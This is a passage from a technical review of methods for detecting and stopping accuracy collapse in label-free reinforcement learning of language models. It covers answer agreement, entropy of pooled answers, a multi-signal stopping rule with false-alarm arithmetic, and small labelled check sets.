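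- **Distance from the training data.** The "shift distance" is the average distance between the centers of these groups and the matching category averages for the original training images. It changed little while accuracy improved and grew during the decline. In the second phase, the correlation between changes in this distance and changes in accuracy was −0.79.

Clustering, like agreement in label-free training, keeps improving after accuracy has peaked. Shift distance was informative because it compared the classifier with something outside the current objective. But calculating it requires the original training data, and Press and colleagues measured changes over whole phases, so their results do not show whether the distance began to grow before accuracy peaked.

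Press and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to He and colleagues' training on problems with wrong majority answers. They removed every image that the classifier initially got right, which was 45% of the adaptation set. Adapting to the rest still raised accuracy on separate images by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they used all the images. Early improvement therefore does not show that the model's initial predictions on its training examples were right.

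The same paper turns changed predictions into an estimate of accuracy. The method records a classifier's predictions for 1,000 images, adapts the classifier for 1,000 iterations, and finds the images whose predicted category has changed. Each counts in proportion to how confident the classifier originally was compared with its confidence on the other images:

$$\text{WF} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction } i \text{ changed}]\; c_i,$$

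where $c_i$ is the confidence percentile of image $i$. A curve fitted to labelled datasets converts this total into an accuracy:

$$\text{estimated accuracy (\%)} = 0.00036\,\text{WF}^2 - 0.32\,\text{WF} + 75.66.$$

The estimated accuracy is 75.7% if no predictions change and 26.1% if the weighted total of changes is 200. The method assumes that images the classifier already handles well form clear groups, so further adaptation should change few of their predictions. Across 23 image datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points, compared with 8.17 for the next-best method, but on the worst dataset the error was 21.6 points.

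The method estimates the classifier's accuracy before adaptation, so even a perfect version would not find the step at which accuracy peaks. It also assumes that new datasets follow the curve fitted to the labelled ones. Press and colleagues tested it on images, so their results are not direct evidence about language models. A version for language models could count changed majority answers, weighted by the original agreement rate, and could help a developer judge whether a model is good enough to begin label-free training. It would need its own labelled problem sets to fit a new curve.

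### Agreement between separately trained runs

Two runs that start from the same model but use different random seeds provide some independent information. If they agree on a share $g$ of problems, their average accuracy cannot exceed $(1+g)/2$, because two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right. For example, runs that agree on 40% of problems have an average accuracy of at most 70%. Agreement does not set a lower limit, because both runs can give the same wrong answer to every problem.

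Agreement between runs can be used to estimate accuracy under a stronger assumption, that whenever a share $q$ of many runs gives some answer, that answer is right with probability $q$. A randomly chosen run gives the answer with probability $q$, so the answer adds $q^2$ to expected accuracy. Two randomly chosen runs also both give it with probability $q^2$, so average accuracy equals average agreement. Two runs that agree on 80% of problems are therefore probably about 80% accurate. Garg and colleagues warn that such estimators need well-calibrated confidence on the data in question, which models often lack on unfamiliar data. Label-free training makes the assumption less plausible because it raises confidence whether or not answers are right.

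Comparing training runs would reveal collapses in which different runs settle on different answers. If one run answers 1 to every problem and another answers 0, the two never agree, even though each run's own agreement rate is perfect. Runs could diverge this way by chance. In Ding's simulations, which began with two equally popular answers, only random sampling could tip a run toward one of them. Near the critical number of problems, some runs with identical settings collapsed and others did not.

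The comparison fails when both runs inherit the same mistake from the starting model. If the model usually leaves out 1 and 72 when it counts the divisors of 72, both runs will probably learn to answer 10. Training a second run also doubles the compute required. He et al. repeated some experiments with three seeds but report whether each run collapsed, not how often the runs gave the same answers, so it is uncertain how early this signal would give warning.

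### Variety of final answers

The direct test for a shared answer is to pool the final answers to many unrelated problems. If $q_a$ is the share of problems to which the model's majority answer is $a$, the entropy of the pooled answers in bits is

$$H = -\sum_a q_a \log_2 q_a.$$

If a hundred problems have a hundred different answers, the entropy of the answers is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. If 80 problems share one answer and the other 20 all have different ones, the shared answer contributes 0.26 bits and the others 1.33, for a total of 1.59.

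| Problems with the shared answer, out of 100 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 6.31 |
| 20 | 5.78 |
| 50 | 3.82 |
| 80 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0 |

Entropy falls slowly at first. When the share of the most common answer grows from 1% to 10%, entropy falls by only 5%. The share is therefore a better early warning and is easier to interpret.

The starting value matters because many problem sets have repeated answers. The entropy of answers to a multiple-choice test with four options cannot exceed two bits, even if the model gets everything right, and small whole numbers are common answers in mathematics. The developer should use the same problems for each measurement, since changing them could also change the variety of answers. Missing answers should count as a separate category. Shafayat and colleagues count votes only from solutions with a readable answer, so a model that often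 fails to give one can still have a high agreement rate.

Pooled entropy separates some runs that have similar rewards. If a model settles on a different answer to each of 30 problems, its agreement rate is 1 and its pooled entropy is 4.91 bits. If it gives the same answer to all 30, its agreement rate is still 1 but its pooled entropy is zero. Pooled entropy would also catch the small Qwen model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that always answered 0, even though its working and response length might have looked normal.

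The entropy of a model's answers across problems cannot detect confident errors that are specific to each problem. A model that gives a different wrong answer to each of 100 problems has zero accuracy, but its answers have 6.64 bits of entropy, the same as those of a model that gets all 100 right.

Ding's small Transformer shows this blind spot in practice. Its task had two possible answers, and Ding added a reward for keeping them balanced across each batch. The reward stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network became confident and used both answers, but it chose between them by a pattern unrelated to the task. Rewarding variety also makes a loss of variety less useful as a warning, because training then maintains variety whether or not the answers are right.

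Checking whether answers depend on the question has worked in a related setting. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) studies models that get worse when their prompts contain too many worked examples. It measures a "copy rate", the share of answers that repeat the label of the last example, and stops adding examples before that rate climbs. The method doesn't require correct answers, but it works because the researchers already knew which shortcut to look for.

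Ding also proposes a forecast that a developer can calculate before training. For votes among three samples and two possible answers, each problem contributes

$$F'(p) = p(1-p)\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - 6\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability of the leading answer. If the average over all problems is positive, a small shift toward one shared answer will grow. A problem with $p = 0.6$ contributes +0.106 and one with $p = 0.9$ contributes −0.041, so a set that mixes these two kinds is at risk when more than about 28% of its problems are the undecided kind.

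Ding's fuller forecast for the small Transformer was poor at predicting whether a run would collapse but better at ranking runs. Between a run that collapsed and one that did not, it gave the collapsed run a higher risk about 87% of the time. The forecast could help rank training sets by risk, but it would be unsafe to treat it as proof that a run will stay stable.

### A stopping rule and its false alarms

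A rule based on several signals could work as follows. The numbers are illustrative and would need adjustment for each model and task.

1. Set aside 200 unlabelled problems and never train on them. Sample 16 solutions to each from the starting model, and record the majority answers, the share of the most common answer across problems, the share of missing answers and the average length.
2. Repeat the measurements every 25 steps and save a copy of the model each time.
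3. Pause if, at two checks in a row, the most common answer across problems or the share of missing answers is at least ten points above its starting level. Also pause if the average length has doubled or halved.
4. Read some of the solutions. If they look degenerate, go back to the last copy saved before the measurement began to move.

The rule leaves out high agreement because so many stable runs have it. It requires two checks in a row because repeated testing produces false alarms. If a single check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 independent checks have a 39% chance of at least one. Requiring two in a row would cut this to about 0.5%. In practice the chance would be higher than 0.5%, because consecutive checks use the same problems and similar models, so false alarms would cluster.

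*StopLoss* (2026) has a better way to set thresholds. It trains a monitor to predict when an AI agent will fail at a task, so that the software can stop the agent early. The monitor gives a failure score at each checkpoint, and a single score above the threshold ends the run. To calibrate the threshold, *StopLoss* takes the highest score from each successful run and chooses a value that would have stopped no more than a given share of those runs. This accounts for repeated checks without assuming they are independent.

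The same calculation could apply to label-free training. If 19 earlier runs stayed healthy and the threshold is the highest value any of them reached, a similar healthy run has a 5% chance of exceeding it. But confirming that the 19 runs were healthy takes correct answers. The new run must also resemble them, so a change in model, reward or problem set could make the threshold useless.

Some false alarms would remain. The rule on length could stop training when a model has begun to explain its work more fully or has stopped second-guessing itself. The rule on shared answers could stop training when a model has learned to give the same answer to more problems because that answer really is common. Reading the solutions should catch many of these mistakes, though less reliably when the problems are too hard for the reader.

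The rule's more serious weakness is that it can miss a gradual decline with no shared habit. In the earlier example of problems that settle at different speeds, accuracy rose and then fell while agreement climbed smoothly. No majority answer changed, so the variety of answers and the agreement with the starting votes stayed the same, and every check in the rule would have passed.

A warning that comes after accuracy has peaked is still useful if the developer has saved earlier copies of the model. In the DAPO run, a copy saved just before the reward jumped would probably have been close to the best one. A run that declines slowly has no such jump to help the developer choose a copy.

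### A small set of problems with known answers

A few correct answers can reveal what all these signals might miss. With 200 labelled problems and one attempt at each, the standard error at 50% accuracy is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200} = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

A paired comparison of two saved copies on the same problems is more precise. If 15% of problems go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the ten-point drop has a standard error of 3.1 points and is easy to detect. If 10% go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the five-point drop has a standard error of 2.7 points and is only weak evidence of a decline. Testing on a set this small can prevent a severe loss of accuracy, but it cannot locate the peak exactly when the accuracy curve is nearly flat.

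Shafayat and colleagues tested the idea with 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. The copy with the highest accuracy on this set was also close to the best on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. This is encouraging because the check set and the tests contained different problems, though all were competition mathematics.

The computation is small compared with training. One attempt at each of 200 problems takes 200 solutions, while a single training step in that run took 512. Eight attempts at each would take 1,600 solutions, about as many as three training steps. Making eight attempts at each problem every 50 steps would add about 6% to the number of solutions the model generates.

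Finding suitable problems is harder, since the method is meant for problems without known answers. A check set of easier problems may mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' run with Qwen3-4B and the entropy reward, a developer who checked only MATH-500 would have seen a large gain at step 80, although accuracy on AIME 2025 had fallen far below its starting level. Reporting the final accuracy fairly also requires a separate set of problems, because choosing the copy of the model that scores best on the check set inflates its score there.

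*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that every unsupervised method it tested eventually collapsed on the validation set. The researchers therefore stopped each run at peak validation accuracy and tested that version of the model. On two Qwen3 models, one label-free method then beat training on correct answers. But choosing the stopping point this way requires correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method would work for a developer who has none.

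A developer could instead use the labels for training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) replaces selected pseudo-labels with correct answers and finds that choosing the problems well makes collapse much less severe. Its best strategy, "Oracle", tends to pick problems whose majority answer is wrong, which is hard to do without already knowing the answers. Problems chosen this way also cannot serve as a check set, because the model has trained on them and they are not typical of the rest.

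To measure the change in accuracy between two saved copies of a model, a developer needs correct answers only for the problems on which the copies disagree, and those problems can be found without labels. Suppose both copies attempt 1,000 unlabelled problems once. On 100 the answer goes from right to wrong, on 50 from wrong to right, and on another 50 from one wrong answer to a different one. Looking up the correct answers to those 200 problems measures the five-point drop with a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 200 problems chosen at random. It doesn't show how accurate either copy is, because the 800 unchanged answers could all be right or all be wrong.
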